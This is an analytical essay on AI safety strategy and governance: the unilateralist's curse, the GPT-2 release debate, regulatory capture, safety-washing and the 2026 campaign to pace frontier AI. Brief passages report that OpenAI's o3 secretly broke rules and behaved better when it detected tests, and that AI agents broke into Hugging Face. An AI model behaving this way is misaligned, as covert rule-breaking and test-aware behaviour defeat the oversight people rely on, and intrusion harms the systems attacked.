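| Law | The legislature can amend or repeal it | Agencies, habits and businesses that grew up around it |
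| New company | The founders can close it while they control it | Its staff's knowledge, its investors' expectations and any race it started |
| Publication of a technical method | The author can publish a correction | The method |

A law may be easier to undo than a company. Repealing a law can take years, and the campaigners who wanted it can't do this themselves, but a legislature can change the rules for everyone. A founder who regrets starting a company may no longer have the power to undo it, as Musk found when he left OpenAI and it carried on without him.

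An action can also become harder to undo than planned. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service that it could have switched off. It planned to later release the model's weights, which are the numbers that make the model work. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Delaying a release preserves the option to cancel it only if the weights are secure.

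Small decisions can also be hard to reverse, especially in a new field. 80,000 Hours explains that journalists copy from earlier journalists, names are hard to change, and an organisation attracts people who already agree with whatever it said first. It also counts fast growth as hard to reverse, since shrinking means firing people. It acknowledges that growing slowly has large downsides too, but thinks people are more likely to overestimate the value of growth because its benefits are easier to see.

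People sometimes want an action to be irreversible. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he used to be keen on unusual governance structures for AI companies, partly because they are hard to undo. By 2025 he was less positive because he had come to see them as very risky and liable to go wrong in unexpected ways. But a safeguard that a company can easily remove gives little protection against incentive drift. Anthropic, for example, could drop its pledge to pause because nobody else had to agree. Irreversibility is a good reason to demand more evidence before acting, but not to reject every lasting commitment.

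### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. He reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but one person was enough. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate a general problem called the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether the action happens, so the group takes harmful actions too often.

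In their model, each actor estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and each actor's error follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five actors decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58%. With 20 actors, it is about 97%.

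None of these actors is selfish or biased, and their average estimate will usually be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the "winner's curse".

The calculation assumes that the actors make independent mistakes. If all five formed their opinions from the same essays and made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrong decision would fall back to 16%, but they would also learn nothing by consulting each other. AI safety is a small field whose members read many of the same things, so their mistakes are probably partly correlated.

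The unilateralist's curse is worse when an action can't be reversed, because everyone must then live with one actor's mistake. If the action can be reversed, other actors can step in, although Bostrom and colleagues point out that the two sides may then waste resources undoing each other's work.

Other actors also make waiting less valuable, since one of them may act first and remove the option. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another group will publish the technique from the earlier example while the first group is studying it. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 54 = +33, which is less than 54 but still much better than publishing now.

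This result depends on the assumption in Bostrom and colleagues' model that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Altman's case for founding OpenAI didn't fit that assumption, since he wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first. When people reason like this, the founder is likely to be the person most confident that his own influence will be good, and he will see the others' reluctance as a reason to hurry.

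### Remedies and the danger of a veto

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways of doing this.

- *Share evidence and reasoning.* This may resolve the disagreement, but the actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the evidence can itself be dangerous. Well-informed people can also go on disagreeing.
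- *Discount your own estimate.* An actor should ask what the action would be worth if she were the most optimistic person able to take it. Careful bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason.
- *Defer in action while keeping your own opinion.* Actors can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

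Discounting works well in the model, even if the actors never communicate. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which actions are as likely to be good as bad. With four actors, the best policy is for each to go ahead only if her estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. For an action whose true value is −1, this reduces the chance that somebody goes ahead from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, somebody still goes ahead 94% of the time, because only one of the four has to pass the higher threshold. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people would struggle to make these calculations in practice, since people rarely know how many others could act or how large their own errors are.

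The curse is reversed when every actor has to agree, because any one of them can then block a good action by underestimating it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The table applies their model to five independent actors under different rules.

| Rule | A harmful action (−1) goes ahead | A good action (+1) goes ahead |
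|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can go ahead | 58% | Over 99% |
| One actor, chosen arbitrarily, decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any two objections stop it | 0.3% | 82% |
| Any one objection stops it | Under 0.1% | 42% |

Giving everyone a veto almost eliminates harmful actions, but it also blocks 58% of the good ones. A majority vote results in far fewer mistakes overall. But the best rule depends on the stakes, and if a harmful action could cause extinction, blocking some good ones may be justified.

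80,000 Hours recommends something between a majority vote and a veto. It advises people to consult others in the field and not to go ahead if a significant minority still thinks the project would do significant harm. It considers the objection that a project is useless to be usually a much weaker reason to stop. The table's rule that two objections out of five are enough to stop a project is one way to make this advice precise.

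Any vote also raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. Leaving them out biases the vote in favour of acting. This would be a serious problem in a vote among the heads of frontier companies, since anyone who thought that building AGI was too dangerous probably never founded such a company.

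Past cases may also count against conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to them, relies partly on this concession.

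They answer that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that earlier societies may have deferred too much for other reasons. They also suggest that an imagined vote on Ellsberg's leak could include the public. His case may also tell us little about the model, because the model assumes that everyone involved is trying to serve the common good, and officials had their own reasons to keep the papers secret. A researcher who ignores colleagues with no stake in the decision has a weaker excuse than Ellsberg had.

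### Connor Leahy and GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size over nine months. It used this *staged release* to study the risks before publishing the largest version. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse.

That June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest version and would release his copy on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing from Google and several hundred euros of his own. He thought OpenAI was wrong to hold the model back and explained why in about 11,000 words, but he also asked readers to change his mind. *Addendum* reproduces his disclaimer, which said he was "absolutely 100% open to the idea" that he was wrong.

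Three OpenAI researchers talked to Leahy for an hour without persuading him. Buck Shlegeris then convinced him to think beyond GPT-2, arguing that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. Leahy cancelled the release six days after announcing it. He still stood by most of his original arguments, so he deferred in his actions while keeping his own opinion, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

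It helped that he had announced his plan first. If he had uploaded the model without warning, Shlegeris's argument would have come too late.

However, Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy. It was much worse than the original, and weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had already released. He called his decision mostly symbolic. The episode is therefore better evidence that people can change their minds about a norm than that they will give up something valuable to follow it.

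It also shows how much depends on whose opinions count. Leahy said that many, perhaps most, of the people who wrote to him fully supported the release. If he had followed the majority of them, he might have gone ahead, while under the minority rule from 80,000 Hours he would probably have stopped. But his correspondents weren't the people who could have released such a model. The organisations that could have were in effect voting against release by holding back. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that several had developed systems to train a model of that size, and that none had yet published one.

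Leahy and several organisations had held back from releasing a large copy of GPT-2, but two master's students soon released their own replication to the public. In *OpenGPT-2* they argued that if they could replicate the model with no experience in language modelling, many others could too, and that such models were the best available tool for countering the text they produced.

There is little sign that this did any harm. In OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found minimal evidence of misuse, although they warned that governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe. Some people on public forums had discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention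 after the first announcement, so OpenAI's warning seems to have created a small attention hazard.

The students may therefore have been right about GPT-2. The most optimistic actor decided, as in the model, but the action may not have been harmful.

OpenAI had also given up part of its option to withhold the larger versions of GPT-2 when it described the model and released a small version. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that motivated people could then replicate the rest. By the time OpenAI released the largest version in November, others had published even larger language models. It kept to its schedule partly to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. The staged approach let OpenAI watch how people used a weaker model before releasing a stronger one, but only the early stages could have delayed misuse by much.

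### Options that somebody else will use

In AI policy, the people who keep an option open often don't get to decide how to use it, although the calculations about waiting assumed they would. For example, campaigners might persuade a legislature to let officials halt large training runs, reasoning that the power could be useful one day and need not be used until then.

Karnofsky rejected this reasoning in his 2025 interview, excerpted in *Quotes*. He said that giving a government a choice is "not a neutral intervention", because you don't know who will be in power or whether they will share your goals. He recalled that people had sometimes been excited about giving government more power and sometimes about giving it less.

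If the safety group learns the truth and makes the choice itself, having the option can't leave it worse off, because it can always do nothing. Now suppose, using the earlier numbers, that officials control the option and have a 50% chance of using it well, for a gain of 100, and a 50% chance of using it badly, for a loss of 120. Creating the option then has an expected value of −10. Better information may not help, because the officials could understand the consequences perfectly and still want something else.

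Despite Karnofsky's objection, campaigners may still be right to seek such powers for governments. If officials can't halt a training run, the company's executives decide whether to continue, and their goals may be no better. If leaving the decision to executives had an expected value of −20, giving officials the power would still be better, at −10.

Campaigners can reduce the danger by asking for narrower or temporary powers. A right to inspect a company's safety tests is harder to abuse than a right to shut the company down, and a law that expires after three years gives the legislature a regular chance to correct mistakes. But a later legislature could also let a good law lapse just when it is most needed.

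## Safety advocacy used by incumbents or turned against the cause

People who campaign for a safety law can't choose who else supports it or how its opponents react. Their work can backfire in three ways:

- *Regulatory moats.* Some rules protect established companies from competitors, through their cost or their design.
- *Safety-washing.* Companies or researchers present ordinary products or research as safety progress, and people relax without good reason.
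- *Backlash.* A campaign provokes organised opposition, which blocks measures that might otherwise have passed.

A regulatory moat that protects incumbents doesn't necessarily increase AI risk. Customers usually pay more when there is less competition, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race with fewer teams can be safer. To show that a moat increases AI risk, a critic has to argue that the companies it protects are more dangerous than the ones it keeps out, or that it is dangerous for a few companies to control AI. Matthew Petti made the second argument in Reason magazine in September 2026. He argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public with neither an understanding of AI nor the technology to defend itself.

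### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* describes how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to support the same laws, because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

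The two groups don't have to cooperate, and the Baptists can be sincere. The law may also do what the Baptists want, so the bootleggers' profits don't show that passing it was a mistake.

Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares AI regulation to the American meat inspection law of 1906. The large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe. In 1906 they mainly argued about who should pay for it, and they persuaded Congress to leave the cost with the government. The law also extended compliance requirements to their smaller competitors. But people who ate meat presumably benefited from inspection too, so it can be hard to judge whether a regulation mainly protects incumbents.

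The cost of complying with a law often doesn't depend much on a company's size. Suppose every AI company has to spend $5 million a year on audits and lawyers. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. Legislators can avoid this disparity by exempting companies below a certain revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone pays | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
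|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

With the exemption, the smallest company has a slight advantage over the largest. The $600 million company is still about 33 times worse off than the largest, and it is probably a more serious competitor than the $50 million one. The law may also affect smaller companies indirectly if they build products on a large company's model or their customers start to demand the same audits.

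### Who supported the state laws

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. If the bill would have protected large AI companies from competition, most of them didn't want that protection, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill even though he owned an AI company, xAI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, also supported it.

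Start-up investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, also opposed the bill. The $100 million threshold exempted nearly all of their companies, but many start-ups relied on models that Meta gave away, and feared that Meta would stop releasing them if it became liable for how others used them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his reasons was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The threshold that protected small companies was therefore also a reason for the veto, which shows how difficult it is for legislators to avoid burdening small companies without creating a false sense of security.

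A year later California passed SB 53, a lighter law that Anthropic supported. Amodei has cited it in response to the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to shield it from competitors. He wrote in 2026 that the law completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic was "ambivalent" about SB 1047, and that it had objected to that bill's lower threshold. He overstated the SB 53 exemption, because smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish some information and report serious incidents. But the heaviest duties start at $500 million, and a company that wanted to burden small competitors would have little reason to ask for a higher threshold.

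OpenAI had changed its position by September 2026, when it called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four pending California bills. Malone News treats this as an attempt at capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. OpenAI may also have preferred these bills to SB 1047, or changed its mind after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Lists of supporters become less useful once a law depends on private auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813, which the nonprofit Fathom promoted, would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court. Any developer could have applied, but the protection would have been worth most to the companies with the most users who might sue. California's AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors, which wouldn't by itself give AI companies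 any such protection. For these measures and Illinois's SB 315, who pays the auditor and what a company gains by passing matter more than which companies praised the text.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Safety-washing can happen without anyone lying. For example, a researcher can report that a new model does better on a safety test that mostly measures how capable the model is.

Richard Ren and colleagues looked for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They worked in three steps.

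1. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths.
2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using principal component analysis. This finds the single weighted combination of tests that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, which here was about three quarters.
3. They compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

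Scores on about half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability. The correlation was roughly 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a developer could have reported progress on truthfulness by training a bigger model. Scores on other tests, including some for bias and for flattering users, had little relation to capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were less safe because they knew more.

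Whether a safety property correlates with capability can depend on how researchers measure it. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when the model gets more answers right. It was strongly correlated with capability, while a measure of calibration error alone was not.

A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capabilities, because it is good if smarter models repeat fewer myths. But that improvement would probably have happened without any safety research, so crediting safety research with it is misleading. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika publicly gave the general advice to measure safety and general capabilities separately, and developers of new safety tests could have followed it.

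The study is now old and included none of today's models. Later work has tried to separate honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and another group of colleagues first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then gave it a reason to say something else. They counted a model as lying if it contradicted its own belief, whether or not the belief was correct. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest.

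Good scores can also mislead if models can detect tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and the nonprofit Apollo Research reported that a new kind of training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules from 13% to 0.4%. However, the training also made o3 more likely to detect a test, and o3 misbehaved less when it detected one. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

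Outside inspectors can also give unwarranted reassurance. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. If evaluators can only publish reports, a company can cite their presence as proof of safety and ignore their findings.

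Amodei partly answered this in November. He proposed laws that would give evaluators access and let officials stop a company from training or using a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Until a legislature passes them, evaluators have only the powers companies give them.

### The campaign to slow AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They asked for preparations for a slowdown but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

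*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi) includes the letter's text and an early count of 1,224 signatures. By a rough count, 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Its writers kept the wording mild enough to attract many people, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it understated the danger.

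On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for more. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree immediately on a common pace. Four days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction within the decade.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly AI agents could behave. The first step of his plan concerned evaluators. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third was to seek an agreement with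 authoritarian countries. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the plan.

President Trump rejected it the next day, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and within a few days called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Vice President JD Vance said he wanted sensible regulation but found it odd that the leading companies were begging the government for it, which he thought looked like a "Trojan horse". In the midterm elections, Democrats attacked the administration for its resistance (凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026)).

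Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the campaign, claimed the campaign had "awakened a sleeping giant". The opponents it named included a senior Pentagon official, the data company Palantir, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called the fears "made up".

However, much of this opposition already existed. By Amodei's account, most of the AI industry had been pushing earlier in 2026 for a federal law to override all state AI regulation. Opponents also had commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, would sell fewer chips if companies slowed down. The campaign may have united existing opponents and given them a better argument without creating many new opponents.

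It also got some of what it wanted. At the end of September the White House announced a voluntary accord with the largest AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the accord as supporting steps similar to his evaluators. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that they could push through AI legislation after January but might face resistance from the White House.

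Backlash could still do harm by making AI safety a partisan issue. Suppose a law backed by both parties would last and be worth 10 units, while a law passed by one party would be worth only 4 because the other would soon repeal it. If the campaign replaced a 20% chance of the lasting law with a 50% chance of the short-lived one, the expected value would be 2 units either way. Nobody knows the real numbers, so it is too early to say whether the campaign backfired.

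Public warnings about backlash existed before the letter, but they were general. Schmied's list included polarising activists, and Ngo warned that trying to control others would backfire. Neither predicted that endorsements from rival chief executives would make politicians suspicious, which is what the campaign's organisers most needed to know.

### The case that it was a bid for a cartel

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made a strong, short case against Amodei's plan on 13 September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes it at length. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" on the most advanced AI, so they could slow down whenever they liked, without permission, an exemption from competition law or evaluators to police companies that were further behind. He said they also had selfish reasons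 to be careful, since customers avoid unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could lead to enormous lawsuits. If they refused to slow down without their preferred regulations, he wrote, people would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture".

Critics on the left raised similar objections. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the proposed exemption from competition law "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He thought nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself.

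The suspicion also has support from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. The New Indian Express cites him in reply to Trump, who had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. On Stigler's view, they never do, because they seek regulation that protects them.

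The evaluators attracted particular suspicion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, and points to Karnofsky's job and family ties at Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be another evaluator. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason not to upset it, even if everyone involved wants an honest evaluation.

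The Stanford Review, a student paper, went furthest, alleging that effective altruists had planned the whole campaign. Much of its evidence is shared funders, old friendships and accounts on the EA Forum. It also found that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. The timing shows that he had arranged the publicity in advance, as people who want attention usually do, but not that he or anyone else was trying to protect Anthropic from competition. Anthropic can hardly have welcomed a former employee telling the public that it was gambling with their lives.

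Some people had publicly warned about capture before the September essay. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block models that failed safety tests. Ojha responded that month in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that such rules "can become an incumbent moat", since large companies can afford lawyers and auditors while "smaller labs get the bill". Ojha still thought it would be strange to leave every release to a company's own judgement. By 8 September, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had argued that Amodei's proposals, including limits on open models, would protect incumbents. Whether these critics were right depends on the details of a law that doesn't exist yet.

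### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who had warned OpenAI about openness in 2015, thought the corporate explanations were clearly false. He gave three arguments against them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026).

Experts with nothing to gain are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, mostly academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Yoshua Bengio wasn't affiliated with a major AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

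Second, the executives held these views before they had companies to protect. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI companies and hoped they could cooperate. The same year he hired an adviser who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. The September plan was therefore much like one he had supported nine years earlier.

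Third, Alexander argued, with good reason, that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that only wanted to burden its competitors could ask the government to require expensive paperwork, without telling customers, jurors and voters that its product might kill everyone. Such warnings also help people who want to ban the product. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the week before Coxon resigned.

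These arguments are very strong against the claim that executives invented the danger to make money, but weaker against Yandle's explanation, which doesn't require that anyone invented it. Amodei could have believed in the danger since 2013 and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the remedies that cost Anthropic least. An academic who fears extinction also has no particular reason to support Amodei's version of a slowdown over anyone else's.

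### Benefit and intention

One way to assess Amodei's proposed rules is to ask how they would affect competitors. In August he wrote that Anthropic wanted to slow the very best models without constraining companies that were catching up. In November he proposed, among other things, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.

Suppose the leading company is four months ahead of its closest rival and the wait is three months. If only the leader waits, its lead falls to one month after one generation of models, but if both wait, it stays at four. According to Mynavi News, the November rules would cover companies at or near the frontier, so the closest rival would probably have to wait too. A company well behind wouldn't have to wait, and would gain three months on both.

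The rules would therefore protect Anthropic and OpenAI from each other more than from a start-up. Both companies could also spend less trying to overtake each other. They would benefit commercially, but anyone who wanted to reduce racing would also propose such rules, so their terms can't show which of these reasons mattered to Amodei.

Other details count against capture. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness even when they follow the safety rules, so he isn't asking for the protection from lawsuits that Sacks suspected. States could generally pass stricter laws. In November Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a law or an agreement, which partly meets Sacks's challenge to just slow down.

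Restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to assess. These models may be the cheapest competition that Anthropic faces. Anthropic said in the summer that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026). But it supports testing them as they approach the frontier, and a test that no open model can pass could amount to a ban. Nobody can tell whether the test will have that effect until the government writes it.

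Evidence that a law benefited incumbents would come from the market after the law took effect. Researchers could compare how many companies entered, how much money they raised and how far they trailed the leaders, ideally with a similar market that had no such law. There was no federal pacing law by early December 2026, so claims that Anthropic had already gained protection from competitors through one were predictions.

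Evidence of intention would have to come from what executives did in private. Documents might show, for example, that Anthropic lobbied against a threshold it supported in public, or chose a rule because a particular competitor couldn't comply. In May 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license powerful AI. The next month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. OpenAI had called for regulation in general while resisting specific rules, but it was trying to reduce its own burden, which is nearly the opposite of using strict rules to keep competitors out.

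## How well the warning signs separate harmful actions from useful ones

Most of the actions examined so far have critics who think they increased AI risk. The table shows which of the five warning signs each action had, with the signs shortened to attention, knowledge, control, incentives and irreversibility. A sign counts as present if someone reading the plan could have noticed it before the action. These ratings are judgements, and another reader might add or remove a few signs.

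| Action | Signs visible beforehand | Warning at the time | How far people dispute the net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI (2015) | All five | Specific and public, within a week of the launch | Heavily: some think it reduced risk |
| Grant for an OpenAI board seat (2017) | Control, incentives | Specific and public, after the announcement | Heavily: OpenAI could probably have found the money elsewhere |
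| RLHF research (2017–2022) | Knowledge, irreversibility | General and public, in 2020 | Heavily: estimates of the lost time differ widely |
| Students' copy of GPT-2 (2019) | Knowledge, irreversibility | Public, and specific about the model but not this copy | Hardly anyone still claims harm |
| Scaling laws (2020) | Attention, knowledge, irreversibility | None well known | Heavily: scaling may have been coming anyway |
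| Founding of Anthropic (2021) | Knowledge, control, incentives, irreversibility | None well known | Heavily: defenders want a careful company at the frontier |
| Publication of the induction-heads research (2022) | Knowledge, irreversibility | General and public, the next year | Few people claim more than a small effect |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023) | Incentives | Specific and public, a month later | Critics mostly say the promise was weak, not that it did net harm |
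| Epoch AI's FrontierMath deal with OpenAI (2024) | Knowledge, incentives | None well known | Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems |
| Hacking tests (2026) | Irreversibility | General and public, in 2023 | Everyone accepts the damage, but the tests may still have reduced risk |
| Campaign to slow AI (2026) | Attention, incentives | General on backlash, more specific on capture | Too early to judge |

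Nobody has settled whether any of these actions did more harm than good. OpenAI is the most commonly cited example, yet *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) judged it a net positive, mainly because its useful but fallible products had let society discuss AI in concrete terms. This argument counts public attention as a benefit rather than the danger described in the warning sign.

Even Alexander's early warning included a point in OpenAI's defence. After talking to people in the field in 2015, he had the impression that competition was already heating up, and he thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" to make some safety research possible. If so, OpenAI joined a race that others had started. Someone in the discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* similarly doubted that AI developers would have cooperated much better without it.

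Every action in the table shows at least one sign, but this is weak evidence that the signs identify harmful actions, since critics often call an action harmful because it shows a sign. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, for example, Hoffman called OpenAI dangerous because it competed with DeepMind and published its results, and those features account for two of the five signs it shows. A fair test would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the signs, and most of these actions have no such measure.

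### What a list of failures can't show

Suppose 10% of safety actions increase risk overall, and the warning signs appear in 80% of those actions and 40% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Out of 1,000 actions meant to reduce AI risk, 100 increase it, and 80 of those show the warning signs. Of the other 900, 360 also show the signs. So 440 actions show the signs, and 80 of them (18%) increase risk. Of the 560 actions without the signs, 20 (about 4%) increase risk.

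A list of failures can't show how well the signs predict reversals, because it leaves out how often they appear in actions that turned out well. If the signs also appeared in 80% of the harmless actions, a flagged action would have a 10% chance of reversing, the same as any other action, and the signs would be worthless. Someone who studied only the 100 reversals could still mistake them for excellent predictors, because 80 of those reversals had the signs.

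In the original example, the signs are useful because a flagged action is about five times as likely to reverse as an unflagged one. They still produce 4.5 false alarms (flagged actions that do no net harm) for every correct flag. If every action that doesn't reverse does the same amount of good, a flagged action is worth taking unless a reversal would do more than 4.5 times as much harm. For an unflagged action, the limit is 27 times. A sign is therefore a reason to look harder at the possible harm, but only sometimes a reason to stop, since a false alarm can lead people to abandon a useful project.

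### Four actions that few people regret

To check whether useful actions also show the warning signs, we can look at four well-known actions that are not widely judged harmful: a conference with a grant programme, a research agenda, a public statement and a government institute.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies, brought about 80 AI researchers, executives and other experts to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, according to its *2015 a year in review*. An open letter on research priorities followed, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, later counted more than five thousand signatures on it. Musk attended the conference and then gave $10 million for research. More than 300 people and groups applied for the money, and FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

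This programme shows four of the five signs. It involved telling a rich and ambitious man that AI could be decisive. It funded research that others could use and nobody could withdraw. One of the funded projects, led by Christiano, studied how AI systems might learn what people value, two years before the first paper on RLHF. The programme also gave researchers a financial reason to describe whatever they were already doing as safety work.

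Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to the programme, listed among its reservations that work in this field might attract attention and lead to counterproductive regulation, though on balance it expected the opposite. The reservation meets the standard for a specific warning because it was public, concerned this grant and named a mechanism. It is little known now, perhaps because nobody has traced any bad regulation to these grants.

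The evidence on the outcome is fairly good by the standards of the field. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. Open Philanthropy judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. But it had become more worried about researchers nominally addressing safety while continuing their old work, as the incentives sign would lead one to expect. The papers and workshops show that the programme produced research, but not whether that research made AI safer.

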